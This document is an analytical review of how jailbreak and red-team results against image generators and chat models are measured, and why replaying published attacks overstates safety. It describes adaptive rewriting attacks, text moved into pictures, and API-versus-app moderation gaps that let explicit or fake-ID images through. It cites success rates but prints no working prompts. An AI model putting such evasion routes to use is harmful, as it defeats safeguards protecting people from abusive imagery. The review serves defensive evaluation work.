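In the last row, 52% is the share of prompts that succeeded, while 0.3% is the share of attempts that produced a violating image. RPG-RT made 30 attempts for each of its 33 prompts, and three of the images were violating. If those three came from different prompts, 9% of the prompts succeeded. That is still much less than 52%, but a rate based on 30 attempts per prompt isn't comparable with rates based on three.

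The 86% reported for the program FGPI is harder to assess. FGPI's inventors had released no usable code or training data, so Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They report results only for the open generator and never directly re-tested the 86% figure on DALL·E 3. The drop from 55 successful prompts to five is good evidence that the method can fool a weak judge, but weaker evidence about how well the original program worked against DALL·E 3 at the time.

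The team's reproductions of three other methods succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on open generators, close to what the methods' inventors had reported. They never succeeded on DALL·E 3, even according to the judges that the inventors had used, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the failures. DALL·E 3's safeguards must have stopped them, and OpenAI may have added some of those safeguards after the methods became public. The reproductions were not exact, though. Two of the methods had relied on commercial language models to rewrite requests, and those models now refuse to do so, so the team used an uncensored model instead.

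The team also sent 2,048 published attack prompts from another project, DREAM, to OpenAI's models. Gemini judged 0.8% of the resulting DALL·E 3 images to be violations, and none of those from GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in 2026. On this evidence, the newer model was at least as good as the older one at resisting old attacks. This test doesn't show whether it also resists new attacks, which RISE was built to measure.

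### Thirteen percent of what?

RISE has a language model develop general strategies for writing requests and keep the ones that work, instead of rewording one request at a time. For each target, the researchers used up to 2,500 images in this search. They then fixed the five best strategies and tested them with another 1,500 images, three for each of about 500 prompts. A prompt succeeded if at least one of its three images broke the rules. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded in this second stage.

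| Model | According to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Human reviewers rejected between a third and almost half of the apparent successes, even though Gemini was the best judge the team had used in its searches. RISE was also learning from Gemini's scores, so some reward hacking is to be expected. The confirmed rates could also be too low, because people reviewed candidates that Gemini had picked out, and Gemini misses some violations.

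Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes DALL·E 3's 13% rate to ChatGPT. GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, had a rate of 3.3%. The 13% is the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit image in three tries. If every successful prompt produced only one, the share of explicit images would be 4.4%. The 13% also applies only after the attacker has finished searching. During the search, people confirmed violations for 5.2% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 5.7% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2.

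Kharlapenko and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates. With 500 independent prompts, the 95% margins would be about 3 percentage points for the first two models and 1.6 for GPT-Image-2. The real margins are wider because all the prompts for a model came from the same five strategies.

Members of the research team labelled the images themselves, which is a weakness in a study that depends so much on human labels. Three or four of them judged each image in the main nudity set, with minimal guidance, and agreed only moderately. White Circle also has a commercial interest in the results, because it is in the testing business and its founder, Denis Shilov, told reporters that governments should require independent testing. It has ties to the companies it tests as well. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) lists leaders from OpenAI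 and DeepMind among its backers. None of this shows that the labels are wrong, but outside annotators would make the rates more convincing.

Nudity was the main test because all the developers prohibit it and people agree on it more often than on other content. The researchers also tested four other subjects, but Gemini flagged too many of those images for them to check them all, so in most cases they multiplied Gemini's rate by its precision on a labelled sample. The next table gives the estimated percentage of successful prompts, along with the confirmed rates for nudity.

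| Subject | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hate | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

Whether OpenAI's image generators became harder to misuse depends on the kind of misuse. GPT-Image-2 was about a quarter as likely as DALL·E 3 to produce nudity, but more than three times as likely to produce graphic violence and about twelve times as likely to produce images of self-injury.

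The differences outside nudity are rough, however. For violence and self-injury on DALL·E 3, the usual language model found too few violations, so the researchers used a different one to write the prompts. They also ended some of the runs on hate and suicide early. Annotators agreed less about these subjects, partly because it can be unclear whether a red liquid is meant to be blood. The wide gap between 0.9% and 47.0% on self-injury would probably remain with better measurement, but the small differences on suicide might not.

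### Newer versions, higher rates

White Circle also attacked the new image models that OpenAI and Google released after its original tests. In the results EURweb gives, again for nudity and with three images per prompt, the success rate rose from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, and from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare.

If White Circle again used about 500 prompts per model, chance probably doesn't explain either rise. The margin of error would be about 4 points on Google's 11-point rise and about 3 points on OpenAI's 4.5-point rise. But RISE's results also vary from run to run, because a search may or may not find a good strategy. According to Gemini, repeated runs of different lengths on an unchanged open generator ended with success rates between 3.7% and 5.6%, the highest about one and a half times the lowest. Both commercial rates changed more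 than that, more than doubling, but a handful of runs on one open model is a weak basis for comparison.

A bigger uncertainty is whether people confirmed the new violations. EURweb's rates for the older models match the human-confirmed ones in the study. For the newer models, it reports only that the researchers used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, a description that would also fit Gemini's raw scores. If the new rates are raw scores, the correct comparison shows a rise from 15.8% to 20.7% for Google and from 5.1% to 7.8% for OpenAI. Google's rise would then be barely outside the margin of error, and OpenAI's would be within it.

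OpenAI released two versions of GPT-Image-2.5 for developers. Flare is built for speed and Sunburst for precision, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. A rise from GPT-Image-2 to Flare may therefore partly reflect the difference between a general model and one built for speed.

The starting point of the attacks on the new models also matters. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that strategies from one target can be used to start a search on another. If White Circle started from strategies that had worked on the predecessors, its attacks on the newer models benefited from earlier searches. Starting the searches on both old and new models from scratch, with the same budget, would remove this advantage.

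White Circle has suggested two explanations, which Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* describes as unproven. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including those in an attack, or the developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. EURweb adds that changes in either the generator or the moderation could be responsible. Outsiders could narrow down the cause by comparing how often the old and new services returned no picture. If the new service blocked as many requests as the old one but more of the pictures it returned were explicit, the generator or the output filter would be the more likely cause. A drop in blocked requests would suggest more permissive filters.

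OpenAI's record on nudity looks better over a longer period. Even at 7.8%, Flare is well below DALL·E 3's 13.3%. But White Circle measured all of these rates in 2026, and OpenAI may have updated DALL·E 3's filters since its release, so the figures don't show how easy DALL·E 3 was to misuse when it was new.

### OpenAI's tests of the same models

OpenAI compared both versions of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0, using prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader sorted the results into safe images, requests that the safeguards blocked, and unsafe images that a user would have seen. The table shows what percentage of prompts produced these unsafe images, overall and in five of OpenAI's nine policy areas.

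| Policy area | Images 2.0 | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Sexual content | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.64 |
| Hate | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Self-harm | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45 | 3.27 | 2.86 |

OpenAI reported that Flare's rate for sexual content was half that of Images 2.0, whereas White Circle found that Flare's rate for nudity had more than doubled. But OpenAI's result is based on very few images. Its percentages would fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, of which four produced a visible violation on Images 2.0, two on Flare and one on Sunburst. Flare's two violations would be compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. OpenAI found no significant difference in unsafe images shown in any policy area, using McNemar's test. So its results don't establish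 whether sexual content became harder or easier to obtain.

The levels can be compared if both are expressed per image. Each successful prompt in White Circle's test produced one, two or three explicit images, so the share of explicit images was between 1.1% and 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 and between 2.6% and 7.8% for Flare. OpenAI's figure of 2.07% for Images 2.0 is within White Circle's range for GPT-Image-2, but its figure of 1.04% for Flare is below White Circle's range for that model. The two sets of results therefore agree fairly well on the older model and differ only on the newer one.

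OpenAI and White Circle could both be right about Flare, because OpenAI used a fixed attack set and White Circle used an adaptive attack. Their definitions may also differ. OpenAI's sexual category presumably covers more than nudity, and its grader follows OpenAI's policy, while White Circle wrote its own criteria based on the developers' policies.

OpenAI's results also suggest why an update might especially affect protection against nudity. On sexual prompts, Images 2.0 produced a safe picture only 10% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 88% of requests. On hate prompts, it produced a safe picture 83% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 17%. Protection against sexual images depends far more on blocking, so a slightly worse filter would let through more sexual images than hateful ones. This is an inference from the published percentages, and neither OpenAI nor White Circle has tested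 it.

In April, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reported that 27 of 3,112 generated images, or 0.9%, were unsafe and would have reached the user. In September the rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%. OpenAI does not explain the difference, and the prompts, the grader or the safeguards could all have changed in between. Because OpenAI ran Images 2.0 again alongside the new models in September, Sunburst's launch rate of 1.09% can be compared with 1.64%. Comparing it with the 0.9% from April would wrongly suggest that the product had become slightly less safe.

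At least in April, the grader judged each image ten times and OpenAI used the consensus. That reduces random errors but not systematic ones, since a model that misapplies a rule will usually do so all ten times. OpenAI warns in the September card that automated labels may contain errors, but publishes no comparison with human labels like those that exposed the weak judges in earlier attack studies.

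The April results also show that a safer generator can leave the final rate of unsafe images almost unchanged. Before filtering, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% from the thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn forbidden requests into permissible pictures. But the filters missed 12.5% of the bad images from the thinking mode and 3.9% of those from the standard mode. After filtering, about 0.8% of the thinking mode's images would have reached users despite being unsafe, compared with 0.9% of the standard mode's. The violations that remained in the thinking mode were probably more ambiguous, which would make them harder for a filter to recognize.

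White Circle plans to publish its attack software but keep the successful prompts and strategies private. OpenAI could run that software on both models and grade the pictures with its own judge, which would show whether the disagreement comes from the attacks or from the scoring. Any such test would now have to include a third model, Images 2.6, which PCQuest reports OpenAI introduced on 4 November 2026.

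### Refused in the app, drawn for developers

White Circle sent its requests through APIs, which let developers use a model in their own software. Most people use an app instead, where the same model may refuse a request that it fulfills through the API.

In a June 2026 audit, *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs*, AI or Not tried to obtain fake passports, driving licences and identity cards from 16 image models. ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents for children in their apps but produced them through the developer interface. Three other products made convincing ones in their apps.

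AI or Not concludes that the moderation is in the wrong place. That would make sense if the refusals came from a part of the app that developers bypass, such as the chat model that passes a user's request to the generator, but the audit did not examine the systems from the inside. The interfaces may also have had different settings. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that developers who use OpenAI's GPT-Image models can choose between two moderation levels, the default and a much more permissive one. White Circle's 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 applies to the default, so a developer who chose the permissive level would probably see a higher rate.

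The audit is much weaker evidence about how often the models comply. Its headline figure of 92% is the share of attempts (69 of 75), not of models, and it includes poor forgeries. Only five models made documents realistic enough to fool a human reviewer. The testers averaged fewer than five attempts per model across both interfaces, so when a model refused in one interface and complied in the other, the difference could sometimes be chance. AI or Not also sells software that detects AI-generated content, so it benefits when fakes seem easy to make.

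Even so, two clear reversals show that a result from one interface may not hold for the other. A tester who used the ChatGPT app in the spring and the API in the autumn could record a sharp decline in safety caused entirely by the switch. Testing in the reverse order could hide a real decline. White Circle's rates are therefore a better guide to what an attacker with developer access can obtain than to what an app user would see.

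## Why is it not enough to replay old attacks?

Replaying a fixed attack set on every new version of a product is a good way to check whether the developer's earlier fixes still work. But a clean result is weak evidence that the product can resist new attacks. When White Circle replayed published prompts on GPT-Image-2, its AI judge found no violations, but the company obtained explicit images when it searched for new attacks.

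Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much a clean result is worth. It depends on how much likelier that result is on a safe system than on an unsafe one:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *q₁* is the chance that each one succeeds if the system is unsafe, and *q₀* is the chance if it is acceptably safe. A value near 1 means the clean result is no evidence either way, and a value near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. The formula assumes the attacks are independent.

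Suppose each attack on a new list of 100 would succeed 5% of the time on a weak system and 1% of the time on a strong one. The chance that all 100 fail is about 0.6% on the weak system and 37% on the strong one, so a clean result is about 62 times likelier on the strong system. The developer then trains the system on those 100 attacks, and each now succeeds 0.1% of the time whether or not the system is weak in other ways. A clean result is now equally likely either way. It would confirm that the patch still works, but it would be no evidence that the system can resist other attacks.

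### How published attacks lose their value

Published jailbreaks end up in training data. Tülu 3 is a public recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and its safety data includes jailbreaks collected from real users. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with this recipe and tested them on prompts from seven public sources. Some of these prompts were also in the training data, and the researchers had to remove them before testing.

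Filters can have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the published prompts, at 91.0% correct, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. The margin of error on the second figure is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Familiarity with the published prompts may not explain all of it either, because those prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid their purpose behind a professional pretext. The high score was still a poor guide to how the filter would handle new text.

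A fixed set may also contain too few kinds of attack. *aiXamine* (2026) reports an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories of jailbreak, so a model that resists one kind may not resist another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

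An attack may stop being the right one to test even if no developer has patched it. Chang and colleagues trained small text models on the same data with the same safety training, changing only the random seed, and looked for the best of 91 attack templates on each model. The best template stayed the best in 67% of model pairs when they changed the post-training seed, but in only 27% when they changed the seed for pretraining, the long first stage that produces the raw model.

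A broad set of attacks transfers to new models better than a single template does. The 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run. Testers who reuse an old list would therefore still find many of the weaknesses in a new base model, but would probably miss the most effective attack. The new model would also look slightly safer than the old one, because testers had chosen attacks that worked on the old one. These models had at most one billion parameters, so the percentages may differ for commercial products.

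### When the old attacks fail and new wording works

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter on recent commercial models. The study used 7,826 harmful requests to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. Static disguises apply a fixed transformation, such as an encoding or a standard role-play frame. In the persuasion attack, another AI model rewrites the request once without seeing how the target responds. The two adaptive methods revise the request after each response. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

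| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| Persuasion, one rewrite | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| Search through many rewrites | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

A tester who replayed only the static disguises would have measured a success rate below 0.2% on both older models. About seven in ten attempts on each model used static disguises, but the two adaptive methods produced 76% of the confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 92% of those on Fable 5. The row for repeated rewriting is less reliable than the others because Franco completed only part of that test.

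Five AI judges from different companies scored the apparent successes, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four judges confirmed it. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one confirmed 99% to 100% of the attacks it scored, so it had almost no effect on the decision. The new judges still differ widely, confirming between 20% and 67% of the apparent successes, and people have checked only small samples. Fable 5 was the most robust model however many judges had to agree, but Fable 5.1 was the least robust only when at least three had to agree.

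Across the persuasion and search attacks, the success rate rose from 2.72% on Fable 5 to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Some of this rise occurred because Fable 5.1 answered more often. It returned an empty response to 24% of these attempts, compared with 44% for Fable 5. When the models answered, search attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a fairly small difference. The gap remained wide for persuasion attacks, which succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

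Franco also switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, which could have inflated the rise. Franco argues against this partly by claiming that the difference under the search attack disappears when empty responses are excluded, but the paper's own figures of 9.7% and 12.1% contradict that. A better argument is that success on child-safety requests under the same search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not cause. Fable 5.1 probably became easier to persuade, though by an uncertain amount. The tests used only text and left out the filters a finished product would have, which would lower all the rates.

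*PC²* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a study of political images, found an even wider gap between old and new wording. The researchers wrote 240 requests for misleading pictures of 36 public figures and submitted them through ChatGPT's web interface in November 2025. Every request failed in plain English. After the researchers reworded them, 86% succeeded with GPT-4o as the chat model, 68% with GPT-5 and 76% with GPT-5.1. All three chat models used the same image generator, which is older than those in Images 2.0 and 2.5. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could be.

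Replaying published attack methods would hardly have helped. On about half of the requests, the researchers tried three older methods with GPT-4o. The best of these succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 88% for the new method. A tester who had only the older methods would have concluded that political images were well protected.

Choi and colleagues then added checks on both the prompt and the finished image, which reduced the 86% to 11%. The lower figure applies to this style of attack and may not hold for the next one. A strict instruction to the model stopped the attack completely, but Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that in some cases it also blocked every harmless political request in the test. Replaying only the attacks would have made the strict instruction look like the best fix.

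### How testers renew a test set

Generating new items from old ones can keep a test from becoming outdated. Researchers call such a test a dynamic benchmark. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a dynamic benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures.

The procedure starts with a picture and a question from an existing safety benchmark. A language model changes the question, for example by replacing up to five words with synonyms or by adding a description. Other programs may flip or recolour the picture, insert an object, or have an image generator draw a new version from a caption. A third group of changes puts words from the question into the picture or details of the picture into the question. GPT-4o checks whether a redrawn picture keeps the essential content of the original, and if it doesn't, the generator tries again. The models under test then answer the new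 items, and a scorer judges the answers.

The difficulty of the new test depends on the type of change. Wang and colleagues tested InternVL-Chat-V1.5, an open model, on the MLLMGuard benchmark. It gave safe and responsible answers to 40.2% of the original items. Flipping, padding and recolouring the pictures lowered that rate by 3.7 percentage points, replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 13.3, and moving the question into the picture lowered it by 23.1.

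For the main comparison, the researchers applied the last two changes to MLLMGuard and to a second benchmark, VLSBench. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for six of the 17 models. The two benchmarks define a safe answer differently, so only figures from the same benchmark are comparable.

| Model | MLLMGuard, original | MLLMGuard, altered | VLSBench, original | VLSBench, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
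| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.4 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7 | 42.5 | 38.2 | 29.9 |
| o3 | 43.4 | 30.2 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | 24.7 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| InternVL-3-78B | 39.0 | 21.4 | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| InternVL-3-14B | 36.6 | 30.9 | 11.9 | 7.7 |

Every model did worse on the altered items, some much more than others. GPT-4o was ahead of InternVL-3-14B on the original MLLMGuard but behind it on the altered version. The paper's text describes Claude 4 Sonnet as the safest model on VLSBench, but o3 ranks first in its table both before and after the changes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

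Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models had memorized safe answers to the published items. But the altered items are also harder, because moving a question into a picture is a known attack. Applying the same changes to unpublished items could separate the two explanations. If scores fell by as much on those items, difficulty would be the better explanation.

Renewing a test can change the score even if every model stays the same. In *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build a new image-and-text safety test in about a week for $1.34 in model fees, excluding the cost of the 16 graphics processors used. They also replaced the weakest half of an older test, SafeBench, with new items, which raised the average attack success rate across models from 22.8% to 31.8%. Anyone who compared one model version's score on the old test with the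 next version's score on the new test would have seen an apparent decline in safety caused by the change in the test.

Even new test items can be familiar to the models. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examines two fact-checking benchmarks, one fixed and one built from recent claims. All six models showed less sign of having seen the recent claims, but there was still a risk that they had seen some of them.

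Testers can also automate the attacker. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a program that takes a list of harmful goals and uses a few development models to generate and select new attack prompts, so testers can produce a new set whenever the old one is no longer useful. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) describes an automated attacker for models that read images. It keeps adding strategies to its library, and it had the highest success rate of the methods compared on 11 of 12 models.

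A third option is to keep the attacks secret. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, splits the prompts in its ordinary safety test into a public practice set and a private official set, but it withholds all the attacks in its newest jailbreak test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers could otherwise train against the prompts and tune their models to the judge that grades the responses. It cites *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores 26 popular benchmarks on several risks, as evidence that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

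The test sends harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then in disguise. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of its content. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help test this.

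The new version covers only text. An earlier version also included requests that combine text with an image, and MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

Keeping test prompts secret has limits. MLCommons builds its private set from known types of attack, so the set tests whether protection extends to new examples of those types but doesn't cover new types. Outsiders can't inspect the prompts without special access. Sending private prompts to a hosted model also reveals them to its provider, which could store them, so it is sensible to save some for later rounds.

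### A programme in three parts

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends combining repeatable tests, hidden new items, adaptive search and checks on harmless tasks. The table applies this to an imaginary chatbot that accepts text, pictures and speech. The sizes are illustrative.

| Part | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 400 old attacks, including every repaired one, and 200 harmless requests in the same formats | Has something that was fixed broken again? |
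| Refreshed set | 300 new private attacks with the same harmful aims, and 150 new harmless requests | Does the protection extend to wording, pictures and voices it has not met? |
| Adaptive search | 100 harmful aims with up to 20 attempts each, repeated three times | What can an attacker with this method and budget obtain? |

The refreshed set may be harder or easier than the last one, so the tester should run it on the old and new versions of the product at the same time. If the old version is no longer available, the tester has to use results on the fixed core to compare the two rounds.

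Not every change requires all three parts at full size. The next table suggests what to run in each case.

| Trigger | Fixed core | Refreshed set | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Full | Full | Full, starting both from scratch and from the old library |
| More safety training on the same base model | Full | Full | Short |
| New filter or moderation threshold | Full | Full | Short, against the complete product |
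| Change of policy | Judge the stored answers again, then replace outdated items | New items for the changed rule | Only for newly forbidden content |
| New type of input or output | Convert old attacks to the new format | New items in that format | Full, in that format |
| Public report of a jailbreak | Add the attack once someone has reproduced it | Variants of the attack | Short, starting from the attack |
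| Calendar date | Monthly | Every three months | Twice a year |

A new base model needs the longest search because its best attack is the most likely to be different. A short search is also worthwhile after new post-training alone, which changed the best template in a third of pairs in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. Testing only the published wording for a public report would mainly show how quickly the provider had blocked it. Tests on a fixed schedule are meant to catch changes that a provider doesn't announce. In the MLCommons white paper on its earlier jailbreak test, testing is also part of a repeating management cycle.

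Before seeing any results, the developer should decide which ones would stop a release. For the most serious harms, such as sexual images of children or help with weapons of mass destruction, one confirmed successful attack from any part of the test should be enough. For lesser harms, the new version should have to do no worse than the old one. In the fixed core, a reasonable limit would be six attacks that succeed only on the new version and none that succeed only on the old one, since chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. A universal jailbreak or a large rise in refusals of harmless requests should also stop the release.

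If the current product has the same weakness, delaying its successor does not protect users. The developer has to repair the version already in use, or restrict the feature until it is fixed.

Passing the fixed core can't justify a release on its own when the harm is serious but rare. Kaur calculates that 458 prompts with no successes multiply the odds that the true success rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by ten. The same shift in the odds between 0.05% and 0.1% would take about 4,600 prompts with no successes. A good adaptive search can provide such evidence faster. If a search would succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one, a failed search is nine times as likely on the safe system. Those percentages are hypothetical, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones by running the search on systems already known to be weak or strong.

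### Can adaptive results be compared?

*SSP-Bench* (2026) argues that a test refined against one model's weaknesses is tuned to that model and not calibrated for fair comparison. Searches on two versions of a model may end with entirely different attacks. Ulurmak and Kurban add that the mix of attacks shifts during an open-ended search, so the search's success rate does not estimate how common failures are in ordinary use.

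Testers can repeat the same search procedure on each version, even though the resulting prompts differ. If they use the same attacking model, starting library, number of attempts, stopping rule and judge, they can compare the attacker's success rate between versions. A fixed list tends to favor the newer version, because its attacks were usually chosen for working on an earlier model. A separate search on each version avoids that advantage.

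Repeating the search on each version matters because luck affects what it finds. White Circle's results varied even when the generator had not changed, so one run per version could easily suggest a change that had not happened. Each search can be short, since more than half of the first successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step of Franco's search attack, which had at most three steps. A different method might still find weaknesses that this one would miss however long it ran.

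Holding the attacker constant also has drawbacks. Franco replaced the attacking model because it was no longer the strongest available, and a test that kept it would have increasingly underestimated what a real attacker could do. Developers could also learn its habits and train against them, as they do with published prompts. Testers therefore need a constant attacker to compare versions and an up-to-date one to judge the current risk. When they retire the old attacker, they can run both on the same version to measure how much of any difference comes from the attacker. Franco notes that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much the switch contributed to the higher rate on Fable 5.1, but has not run this test.

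## How do developers test and repair filters between releases?

A developer usually learns of a working attack when people are already using the product. Training a new model takes too long, so the developer normally makes a quick repair to a filter or system prompt and a slower one to the model's own refusals. It then has to check that both repairs work and that later updates don't undo them.

### From a report to a regression test

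Suppose a chatbot that accepts photographs and speech gives forbidden instructions when a spoken request is phrased in a certain style. An employee may notice this first, or a hired tester, an ordinary user, or a researcher seeking a bug bounty (a payment for reporting a weakness). The developer's monitoring of live conversations may also detect it. But a report can sit unread in an inbox, and monitoring misses some attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the system that scans conversations caught 94.8% of a deliberately difficult set of biology examples and 80.6% of a cybersecurity set. That system covers only those two subjects, so another would have to catch a violent picture.

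The developer next tries to reproduce the reported attack, which sometimes turns out not to have worked. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of a supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

A developer can also wrongly dismiss an attack that works only occasionally, because the first few tries may all fail. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, repeatedly refused when Axios tried an image jailbreak reported by Mindgard, a British red-teaming company. Mindgard had shared a video of the jailbreak working that same weekend, and said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

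After reproducing the attack in-house, the developer creates variants of it. For a spoken request, these might include other wordings, voices and languages, and the same words typed or shown in a picture. If the variants are too similar, the repair will cover little more than the original recording. The developer also needs harmless requests in the same style, because without them the filter may learn to block the style of speech itself.

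The developer can then make a quick repair by retraining a filter on the variants, lowering its threshold or adding a sentence to the system prompt. It later adds the variants to the next model's refusal training, which gives some protection when a request gets past the filter. That training can fail to carry over from one channel to another, as Lee and colleagues found with text and images.

If a developer trains a model's refusals and its classifiers on the same attack variants, both may miss the same new variant. For biology, OpenAI trains the two separately so that they will not share the same weaknesses.

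Finally, developers add the attack, its variants and the harmless requests to the regression tests. A common-sense precaution is to test the new model with the temporary filter switched off. Otherwise the filter may block every replayed attack and make failed training look successful, and the weakness would then return when engineers remove the filter to reduce overblocking. Testers also have to keep the original recordings and pictures, because a transcript of a spoken attack can't show whether the audio still gets through.

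### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its accounts of the two releases give unusually detailed evidence of how a developer tests and repairs filters between releases, mostly for cybersecurity.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the attacker could still complete 10.0% of the tasks. When OpenAI added more safeguards and repeated the test, the rate fell to 0%.

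The zero applies to that attack. AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round reported by launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks. An ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer, because AISI could read the exact policy wording and see the filters' verdicts in real time. Four private companies also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it addressed all their findings before launch.

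OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and its safeguards together, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions. The old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of them produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. New searches found more jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against those. The three kinds of test gave different results, which is why the programme described earlier has three parts.

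Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how well the model still performs its tasks. Task performance is a sensible criterion for cyberattacks, where a jailbroken model that writes broken code is of little use. It would be a poor criterion for an image filter, because a badly drawn sexual picture of a real person can still do harm.

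OpenAI also ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on the models without the finished product's filters. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the cybersecurity result, 91.5% for the newer model and 59% for the older one, as evidence of greater robustness. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the choice of prompts exaggerates it. AI attackers had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that the older scores do not represent ordinary use.

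Familiarity with the attacks explains only part of Astra's score. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cyber prompts, so even if every failure was in the unfamiliar half, it refused about 83% of those prompts. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that adapt over several turns, so the training seems to have taught it more than a list of known prompts.

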